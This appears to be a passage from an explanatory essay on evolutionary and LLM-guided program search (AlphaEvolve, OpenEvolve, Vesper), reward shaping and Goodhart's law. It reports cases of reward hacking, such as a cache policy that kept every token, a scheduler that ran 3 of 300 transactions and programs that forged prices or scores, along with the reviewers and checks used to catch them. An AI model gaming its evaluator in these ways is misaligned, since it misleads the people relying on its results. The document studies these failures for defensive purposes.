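The program shuffles the tests again for each new parent, so every test sometimes comes first.

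Suppose a program passes the first nine of ten tests and fails test 10, which exposes its bug. Of 100 candidates, 99 behave like the original program and score 9. The other passes test 10 but fails tests 1 to 7, so it scores 3.

| Method of selection | Chance that a given parent is the candidate that passes test 10 |
|---|---|
| Strongest linear rank selection on the total | 0 |
| Random choice | 1 in 100 |
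| Lexicase selection | 1 in 8 |

Every candidate passes tests 8 and 9, so those tests eliminate none of them. The unusual candidate is the only survivor if test 10 comes before tests 1 to 7, and otherwise it is eliminated. In a generation that needs 100 parents, lexicase selection would choose it 12 or 13 times on average. Crossover or further mutation might then keep the change that passes test 10 and undo the damage. Resource sharing gave rare successes among the cellular automata a similar advantage.

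Lexicase selection can help only if someone has written the right tests and the available edits can produce a repair. The candidate that passes test 10 may have done so by deleting the feature that contains the bug, and lexicase selection would still favour it. If no test requires that feature, a variant without it can pass every test and so survive every selection step, whatever the order of the tests.

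The sorting program shows why a new test matters more here than a new method of selection. When the tests check only that the output is in order, a correct sorter and a program that returns an empty list both pass. If the pool contains one of each, lexicase selection picks them equally often. If a further test checked that the output is as long as the input, the empty list would fail, and the correct sorter would win under either lexicase selection or selection by total score. But a program that returned the right number of zeros would still pass, and the correct sorter would have no advantage over it under either method until someone added a test that compared the numbers in the output with those in the input.

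## Evolutionary search with language models

GenProg could only delete, copy and rearrange code that a program already contained. In a newer kind of evolutionary search, a language model writes the changes, so one mutation can introduce a new algorithm. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025. Its programs still exploit gaps in the score. Its results depend on what the language model learned in training as well as on the score, which makes it harder to tell how much the score contributes.

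### A language model in place of random mutation

A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem in ordinary language, an initial program and an evaluation function (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). The system sends some of its better programs to a language model and asks for improved versions. It runs each new program, scores it with the evaluation function, and includes the higher-scoring programs in later requests.

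*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

Most of the earlier searches began with candidates that could not do the task. AlphaEvolve typically begins with a simple program that works but performs poorly, so the bootstrap problem is less common. Its mutations are also better informed, because a language model's edits draw on the problem description and on the code it was trained on. Thompson's mutations flipped random bits among 1,800, without regard to the task of telling tones apart.

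In a problem about Nikodym sets, a hint in the prompt changed what AlphaEvolve found without any change to the score. On a grid of *q* by *q* points with a special arithmetic, a Nikodym set must contain, for every point of the grid, all the other points on some line through it. The aim is to use as few points as possible. At first, AlphaEvolve left out only about *q* log *q* of the *q*² points. Georgiev and colleagues then repeated the experiment, but added to the prompt that a set leaving out about *q*^(3/2) points was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually reached the full amount.

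In some systems the language model can also read the scoring code. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, which uses coding agents (language models that can open files, run tests and correct their own work). Vesper's starting files include the scoring code, so an agent can find an exploitable flaw by reading the code rather than by chance.

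### Evolving a search instead of a solution

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, most of which ask for an object that is as large, small or dense as possible. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. The obvious method, evolving programs that each build one object, can often lose to a conventional search that tests millions of objects, because a call to a language model takes far more computation than testing one object.

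The solution, called search mode, is to evolve programs that search for the object. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score is the quality of the best object it finds. A single call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of tests that each need little computation.

Each new program starts from the best object found so far and has to improve on it, so the kind of program that scores well changes during the run. At first, a program that tries very different arrangements may make large gains. Later, it may find no improvement in 100 seconds, while a program that makes tiny adjustments still can. Several specialised programs often produce the final object in sequence, and the last of them might do badly from a random start. The cellular automata needed harder tests as they improved, and in search mode the tests get harder automatically.

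To search for a general formula, the researchers scored each program on many problem sizes at once, much as Thompson planned to test each circuit on several chips.

### Credit for near misses

Georgiev and colleagues worked on a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another. They found that the search was faster and more successful with a continuous score based on the distances between cylinders than with a score that counted touching cylinders and rejected any illegal arrangement.

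Like Thompson's averaged voltage, a score based on distance can rank failed attempts. For example, a gap of 0.1 millimetres between two cylinders scores better than a gap of 1 centimetre. Georgiev and colleagues say only that continuous scores helped in some cases, and give no figures for the cylinder comparison.

Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve ran into the same problem. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 of them as they created more than 2,300 experiments over three months. One wanted to cut a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (the equivalent of planes in any number of dimensions) as possible. The search kept producing new ideas, with no indication of whether they were getting closer to a solution. The mathematician considered giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but worried that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A member of the AlphaEvolve team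 suggested a high penalty for each missed edge.

The size of the penalty matters. Suppose the cost of an arrangement, which the search tries to lower, is

cost = number of hyperplanes + *c* × number of missed edges

For illustration, suppose a complete solution uses six hyperplanes and costs 6. If *c* is 0.5, an arrangement of five hyperplanes that misses one edge costs 5.5 and ranks ahead of the complete solution, although it doesn't solve the problem. If *c* is 10, the same arrangement costs 15 and ranks behind. It still ranks ahead of a five-hyperplane arrangement that misses two edges, which costs 25, so the cost still ranks incomplete arrangements by how close they are to a solution.

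### The cache policy that kept everything

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of an exploit in this kind of search. As a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy is a rule for choosing which tokens' results to keep and which to discard. The researchers evolved such policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve.

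A good policy has to discard a set share of the cache and still let the model answer questions accurately. The score was

fitness = 0.25 × *S*₁ + 0.75 × *S*₂

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the results on two samples of RULER, a benchmark that tests how well models use long prompts. The formula had no term for the amount of cache discarded. It relied on each program to return a list of the right length.

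In one set of four runs, two produced policies that scored 95.6 on the full benchmark while supposedly discarding 88 per cent of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with its whole cache. The scores were suspiciously close, so Poudel and colleagues checked which tokens the policies kept and found that they kept all of them.

The original code arranged the tokens so that the most important came last, then returned only that last part of the list. In both runs, a mutation had removed the second step by deleting five characters, so the program returned the whole list. The evaluator didn't check the list's length. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, a policy that discards 88 per cent should return about 490.

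After the researchers restored the missing step, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the best existing method in the comparison scored 70.6. The exploit had hidden the 41-point difference between the policies, because a policy's ranking of tokens has no effect if it keeps them all. Selection therefore no longer favored better rankings among programs that carried the mutation.

The fix was to check the length of the list before scoring a program, and to reject any list of the wrong length as invalid. Rejection is safer than a lower score here, because the extra accuracy might still have outweighed a small penalty.

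A similar failure occurred in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1073, the best program scored about 90.7, within about half a point of the researchers' best policy, while discarding 83 per cent of the cache. At iteration 1264, it was overtaken by a program that scored about 95.6 but had lost the same step and kept the whole cache. A working length check would have rejected this program, so the run apparently did not have one.

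This time the mutation changed a part of the program that the language model was not supposed to edit. Markers and a comment in the code showed which part it could change, but OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention them and the system did not reject edits outside them. Poudel and colleagues reported the program from iteration 1073 as the run's result. They warn that the result comes from a single run, because two others started at the same time stalled.

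Other choices in the evaluator also shaped the results. One policy evolved with only 12 per cent of the cache discarded, and it scored 85.5 in that setting. With 83 per cent discarded, it scored about 40 points below existing methods. In another experiment, a program needed at least 45 points on a first test to advance. The search started from a simple existing method, and in 500 iterations no program scored above 6.2, so any improvements were too small to help a program qualify.

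### Reviewing evaluators and candidates

Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve also often encountered exploits. One reported a program that created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but that function still has to handle whatever objects a program returns. Georgiev and colleagues describe another gap, in which the evaluator checks a condition such as positivity at a limited number of points, so a candidate function can pass the check and still be negative between them.

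AlphaEvolve's developers added a critique agent, a language model that reviews each experiment for known weaknesses before it starts. Bäuerle and colleagues say the agent was good at finding common problems, but that new exploits still often appeared during the search. Users therefore ran short trials, looked at the resulting objects and restarted with a corrected score. This evidence comes from interviews and usage records that the system's own developers collected, and it does not measure how many exploits the agent prevented.

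In Vesper, a second agent reads each program's code after it is scored and judges whether the program solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper then excludes suspect programs from the pool of possible parents.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on the problem of packing 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The table shows the better of two runs for each condition.

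| Model that wrote the programs | Review of candidates | Share flagged | Highest score recorded | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | – | Over 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

A score above ten billion is impossible because the total area of the circles cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum of 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. For the runs without review, the researchers discarded scores above 3 afterwards. This filter removes absurd results from the final report, but it doesn't stop them from producing offspring during the run, and it would miss an exploit that scored 2.7.

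In principle, an exploit could become the parent of most new candidates in its group. Vesper divided its population into five groups of at most five programs, and 70 per cent of the time it chose parents from the top 20 per cent of a group, which in a full group is a single program.

However, the results do not show that excluding suspect programs helped. With the stronger model, the best valid scores in the table are the same with and without review, although Ishibashi and colleagues write that exclusion improved the search. When the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts, the reviewer flagged 16.6 per cent of the stronger model's programs, and the best score was slightly lower with review than without it. With the smaller model, the reviewer used part of the budget and found nothing to exclude.

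The difference between the models is better supported. The reviewer flagged none of the smaller model's programs, and that model's runs without review produced no impossible scores either. But this is one task with two runs per condition. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, argue more broadly that large models can make such failures worse. Their paper is a sequel to the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues and contains 26 first-hand stories from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. It is limited as evidence in the same ways as the earlier collection.

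### When good scores are partly luck

A program can also rank too high without exploiting anything. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. These probes had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from an existing design and tested about 2,500 others, scoring each by its errors on validation data kept separate from the training data.

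The researchers later measured an early design and the final one on different test data. Their error measure counted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Design | Weighted test error | Attacks missed in long prompts | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 3.53% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Early evolved design | 2.87% | 7.8% | 42.3% |
| Final evolved design | 2.53% | 4.8% | 11.3% |

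The gains were smaller on test data than on validation data. Kramár and colleagues think much of the large early improvement came from chance, because a probe's performance depends partly on its random initial values. If all 2,500 designs were equally good and luck followed a normal distribution, the highest measured score would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the true value. The researchers reduced this effect by training each design several times. Averaging the scores from four independent trainings, for example, halves the standard deviation.

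The early design was fairly simple and already achieved about two-thirds of the improvement on test data. The final design was structurally complicated, and programs from late in the run contained odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues suspect that one of their prompts was the cause, because it asked for crazy ideas that nobody else would think of. A probe they designed by hand did about as well as the final evolved one, with no statistically significant difference.

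The score used in the search left out jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, so it did not penalize designs for missing them. Both evolved designs missed more jailbreaks than the starting design did, as the last column of the table shows. The table compares one trained probe of each design, so chance may explain part of the difference.

### Independent sampling at the same cost

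If a language model can write a good program from the task description alone, evolution may add little. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three evolutionary systems with independent sampling, in which the model writes each program without seeing earlier attempts. The evaluator scores all the programs, and the highest-scoring one is the result.

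Researchers usually give both methods the same number of programs. But an evolutionary request includes earlier programs, so it uses more tokens. In 600 runs on five tasks, an evolved program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the system and task, while an independent sample took between 4,000 and 6,000. The table shows the best evolved score divided by the best sampled score, with the range across the three systems.

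| Task | Cost of an evolved program relative to a sample | Same number of programs | Same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Sending data between cloud regions | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

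At equal cost, evolution was at most 5 per cent ahead in 12 of the 15 comparisons, including one in which it was slightly behind. It had a clear advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that a good program for this task can be improved many times in a row, whereas on the other tasks starting afresh works almost as well.

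The figures for database transactions exclude an exploit in which an evolved program raised its score by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions. When the researchers required all 300, the system's score fell from 5.06 to 1.02 times that of the best sample. In the worst run, more than a third of the candidates had received the exploit's score. A program for sending data between cloud regions supplied its own false prices, which the simulator used to calculate its cost. Rerunning the program gave the same low cost, so the researchers had to compare its prices with those of the real network.

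In independent sampling, the score affects only which program wins at the end, not what the model proposes. Whether that matters depends on how often the model writes a good program unaided. If one sample in a thousand is good enough, 8,000 samples will almost certainly include one. If the figure is about one in a million, as it was for the 20-bit string with a single correct answer, the chance is only about 0.8 per cent, and credit for partial progress becomes valuable.

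The comparison does not establish that evolution is usually unnecessary. It stopped when the supply of samples ran out, after about a fifth of the tokens logged for the evolutionary runs. By then sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still making progress, so Oved and colleagues describe evolution's measured lead as a lower bound. They repeated parts of the study with two other language models. One gave the same pattern on the two mathematical tasks, and results from the other showed that the size of the lead also depends on the model.

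A lead of a few per cent can also be important. In the circle-packing problem used to test Vesper, the best human result was 2.6340 and AlphaEvolve's was 2.6358, a difference of less than 0.1 per cent. A lead of 1 to 4 per cent could therefore separate an ordinary packing from a record.

Ishibashi and colleagues found that testing fewer candidates, with more tokens used on each, can give better results. With 40 million tokens and the same language model, Vesper tested 452 programs and reached 2.63599, while OpenEvolve tested 1,510 and reached 2.54142. Both systems used evolution, so this doesn't show whether selection between programs helped. But Vesper's agents could run the evaluator and correct their code before submitting it, so the score could also guide the work on a single candidate. Oved and colleagues cite another alternative, by Beck, Ogren and Kobren, that drops the archive of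 programs but still asks the model to edit the best verified solution, so the score still affects what the model does next.

The cache experiments suggest that the starting program can matter as much as selection. The policy that Poudel and colleagues recommend started from a program that already scored about 91.2, and evolution added only about 0.2. An earlier run of 500 iterations from a weaker program reached 73.4. None of the programs in that run used the measurements of token importance that the recommended policy relies on, although the model could have used them. The researchers then rewrote the starting program to show the model the names of these measurements, and limited the model's edits to the formula for ranking tokens. Another run of 500 iterations, on the same benchmark and with the same share of the cache discarded, reached 90.1.

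## When an intermediate reward changes the answer

Experimenters have given credit for results that fall short of the finished task, from Thompson's circuits to the mathematical searches with AlphaEvolve. Such a reward can change which candidate is best. It can also change only which candidates the search reaches, in which case Doncieux and Mouret call it a process helper. Or it can leave the order of the candidates unchanged, and then rank selection is unchanged too.

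Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. The table shows how three robots score after the experimenter adds different rewards.

| Robot | Goal only | Plus 5 for every robot | Plus up to 2 for failures that end close | Plus 1 for every step towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 10 | 15 | 10 | 13 |
| Circles near the goal | 0 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
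| Never moves | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The 5 points have no effect on rank selection. The 2 points distinguish between the robots that fail and keep the successful robot in first place. With the reward for each step, first place goes to a robot that never arrives. Lenski's rewards for simpler logic functions also changed which organism was best, although that organism could still perform EQU.

### Potential-based shaping

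The reward for each step has a real counterpart in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions to choose by using the rewards that follow them. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

A shaping reward is an added reward for intermediate behaviour, meant to guide a search towards the intended task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add one without changing the best behaviour. The experimenter gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. A move from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns an extra

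*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper, which share its title, give a small bicycle problem. The rider moves along four points in a row. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and the final move from the fourth point to the goal adds 100. If every forward move adds an extra 3, a move forward and a move back together add (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so with unlimited time the rider does best by never reaching the goal. If the four points instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move still adds an extra 3, but a backward move subtracts an extra 3, so the two moves together total −2, as they did before shaping.

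The theorem covers every problem of this type. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and any policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. To see why, let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the highest total reward that the learner can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. It equals the immediate reward *R* plus the best that can follow:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [*R* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

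Now subtract Φ(*s*) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(*s*′) inside the brackets:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = average of [*R* + *F* + γ max (*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − Φ(*s*′))]

This is the same equation for the problem with the added reward, so shaping lowers the value of every action in state *s* by Φ(*s*), and the best action remains the best. Klassen notes that the value of any other policy also falls by Φ(*s*), so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

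*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may change the optimal policy, unless the experimenter knows more about the problem. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the experimenter knows something about how actions lead from one state to another.

### Why this kind of shaping cannot guide selection

An evolutionary program usually selects on the total score from a whole test, and the shaping rewards cancel in that total. The following argument is derived from the formula, not from experiments.

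Take a test with no discount (γ = 1) that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, and so on up to *s*ₙ. The added rewards sum to

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)] = Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. Without a discount, the theorem also requires every test to end in a state with zero potential, so only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. If all candidates start in the same state, they all receive this same amount, and their ranking does not change.

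Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from its goal, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. One robot stops 2 metres short with 8 points, and another stops 8 metres short with 2. When time runs out, both move to the end state, which adds 2 points for the first robot and 8 for the second. Both finish with 10, so the scores give the search no early signal of which robot got closer.

If an experimenter left out that last step, the first robot would lead by 6 points, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. The score that misled the robots in Lehman and Stanley's maze has this form, since it was a constant minus the final distance.

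Discounting doesn't restore the guidance if the score uses the same discount as the shaping reward, because the shaping rewards still sum to −Φ(*s*₀). Discounting only one of them can reward a robot for staying far from the goal. If the experimenter computes *F* with γ = 0.99 but adds up the rewards without a discount, a robot that stands still at distance *d* earns 0.01*d* at every step. Over 100 steps, it earns 8 points for standing 8 metres from the goal but only 2 for standing 2 metres away.

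Under fitness-proportionate selection, adding a constant to every score does change how strongly the program favours the better candidate, though not which one it favours. With scores of 1 and 2, the better candidate is twice as likely to be selected, but adding 10 to both makes it only about 9% more likely.

Shaping can help a reinforcement learner because the learner adjusts its estimates after each step, before the total reward is known. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial *Q* estimates include the potentials. An evolutionary program that keeps only each candidate's total has no such estimates to adjust. Shaping could still help candidates that learn during their tests, as Hinton and Nowlan's organisms did, if the candidates learned from the reward at each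 step.

### Scores that only break ties

An experimenter can guide the search and still keep the best candidates by using a tie-breaking score. Every candidate that does the task ranks above every candidate that fails, and a second measure ranks only the failures. Layzell's amplitude reward did not quite fit this description, because it also affected the ranking of working oscillators.

A score that only breaks ties doesn't change which candidates are best, but it can still lead the search away from them. In the deceptive maze, any success ended the run, so distance from the goal only ranked candidates that had failed. It still led most populations into dead ends.

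When candidates take several tests, averaging their scores can rank one that never succeeds above one that does. Suppose there are ten tests, each worth 1 point for a success and up to 0.9 for a near miss. A candidate that succeeds once and earns nothing on the other nine tests averages 0.1, while a candidate that never succeeds but earns 0.9 every time averages 0.9. To keep partial credit as a tie-breaker, the program has to compare the number of successes first and use partial credit only when those numbers are equal.

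### Four varieties of Goodhart's law

Tie-breaking requires an evaluator that can detect success. Often it can't, and the experimenter has to reward a proxy throughout the search. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that selecting for a proxy can break the relationship between the proxy and the goal. The paper mentions evolution as an important form of such selection, because each generation of candidates comes from those selected in the previous one.

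Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the measure is imperfect. A candidate with a very high score probably has a high true value, but the score probably also includes an error in its favour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

In extremal Goodhart, selection moves candidates outside the range in which the proxy correlated with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than the instrument can withstand. Krcah's second measure of jumping failed in a similar way once the creatures evolved into long poles.

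Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy, or something connected with it, without having the usual effect on the goal. A teacher who changes a student's marks doesn't make the student learn more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a less obvious example, in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better.

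Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. An evolved circuit has no goals, so this variety doesn't fit most evolutionary searches. The program that deleted GenProg's target files is harder to classify because it interfered with the measurement, as the teacher did, but it did so through a random edit and gained nothing from it.

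### How much of a winning score is error

The regressional variety is simple enough to calculate. Write the measured score as

*M* = *G* + *E*

where *G* is the true value and *E* is the error. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.249 standard deviations above the average, so the best of 50 candidates scores

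2.249 × 1.414 ≈ 3.18

Because *G* and *E* vary equally, each accounts for half of a high score on average. The winner's expected true value is therefore 1.59, compared with 2.25 if the program could select on true value directly.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that Bayesian statistics can largely deal with this variety, while Manheim and Garrabrant write that nobody can avoid it. Both are right in a sense, because the experimenter can correct the estimate by halving it, but halving every score leaves the same candidate with the highest score.

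Averaging four measurements raises the winner's expected true value to about 2.01 if the error is different each time. More tests don't help if the error comes from a fixed property of the candidate, and such errors can build up over the generations.

Large, rare errors are worse than this calculation suggests. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) argue in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur (the tail of the error's distribution). They call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm.

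Suppose one candidate in a thousand triggers a bug worth 100 points, enough to win. A population of 50 has about a 5 per cent chance of containing such a candidate, and a population of 5,000 has a chance above 99 per cent. If the bug has nothing to do with true value, the winner's expected true value is 0, the same as a random choice. If triggering the bug also damages the candidate, its expected true value is below 0.

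These calculations assume that the error is independent of the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account without that assumption.

### When a proxy can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe no matter how the search proceeds. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. In the unhackable case, one function may still rank two policies that the other leaves tied, as a tie-breaking score does with failures.

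Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Treating rooms of different value as equal can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen.

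These results hold for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. Now allow it to choose at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, averages 0.5 on the safe proxy and 0.5 in true value. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day gets 0 on the proxy and 1 in true value. The proxy that looked safe now prefers the worse robot. (The random robot is an added illustration.)

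Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies includes every small change to the action probabilities of at least one policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The total reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two reward functions use different weights, some small change in behaviour will usually raise one total and lower the other. The result still holds when the set is limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

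They reach a more hopeful result for finite sets of policies. Every reward function can be paired with another that is unhackable relative to it and that neither ranks the policies identically nor gives them all the same value. The proof gradually changes the first function into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, so at the first tie the altered function gives equal value to policies that the original ranked differently, but it has not yet reversed the order of any pair.

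*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this theorem, showing that it fails if the policies' visit counts (how often they take each action in each state) all lie on one line. The simplest case is a set of two policies. If the first scores higher under the true reward, a proxy can only rank them the same way, reverse them or score them equally, and none of these is the kind of proxy the theorem guarantees.

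The same paper extends the argument from faulty rewards to faulty simulators. If policies can vary freely, and a simulator and the real world do not rank them identically, then some pair of policies will come out in opposite orders, provided both can tell at least some policies apart. The paper therefore also asks when all such reversals must be small. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ. Then no reversal exceeds ε in both the simulator and the real world, as long as the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

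*H* = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With an error of 1 per cent and a tolerance of 1 point, *H* is 11 steps. This is the worst case, and a particular simulator may be safe for much longer.

Hackability is a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single reversed pair makes two functions hackable, even if no search would ever encounter it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. That definition starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts the proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

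### When the score omits something valuable

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a different mistake, in which the score measures some valuable features correctly and omits others. In their model, more of any feature is always better, but the features compete for limited resources. They prove that if the search settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were higher, the search could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise the score.

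Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value four features, and the squares of the amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the score counts only the first two features, and none can fall below 0. The starting values are illustrative.

| Stage | First two features | Other two features | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 and 1 | 7 and 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 | 20 |
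| Highest score | 7.07 and 7.07 | 0 and 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The score rises throughout, while the true value rises and then falls below where it began. The loss is limited here because the omitted features stop at 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which maximising any fixed, incomplete score eventually makes the true value arbitrarily low, whatever algorithm is used. An omitted feature must be able to fall far enough, and pushing any feature too far in either direction must make the result impossible or undesirable.

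They also analyse two remedies: holding the omitted features constant and revising the score as the situation changes. In the table, a designer who stopped partway and added the other two features to the score would keep the gain. Revising the score works in their model only if the search doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react.

### Which assumptions fail in a finite run

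Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the search eventually reaches the highest possible score or gets arbitrarily close to it. An evolutionary run may stop well short of that, as most of the cellular automata runs did. Such a run could end near the middle row of the table, where the incomplete score has only helped.

For this reason, stopping early can be a deliberate safeguard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among studies that discuss limiting optimisation to reduce the risk from faulty objectives. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as pressure on the proxy grows. In one version of these conditions, extra pressure must steadily shift probability towards higher proxy scores. Mutation and crossover keep introducing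 new kinds of candidate, so the true reward in an evolutionary run could rise and fall several times.

The assumption that features compete can also be wrong. Ostrowski's digital organisms mostly kept the logic function AND even though it earned no reward, because mutations that removed it often lowered fitness. A feature that shares parts with the rewarded behaviour may survive for the same reason.

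Skalse's first theorem requires policies that can vary continuously. Thompson's circuits came from a finite set of bit strings, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The theorem for finite sets shows that some unhackable proxy exists, but the experimenter may not have chosen one. A reversed pair matters only if the search encounters it, and Thompson's run tested only a minute fraction of the possible circuits.

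Both of Skalse's theorems also assume that the score is a sum of rewards for individual steps, which many evolutionary scores are not. Krcah scored the greatest height during a test, and Thompson used the absolute difference between two totals. Novelty search is even further from this form, because a robot's score depends on what other robots have done, so the same robot can rank first in one generation and last in another.

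The regressional effect needs none of these assumptions. One round of selection among 50 candidates with noisy scores is enough to produce it.
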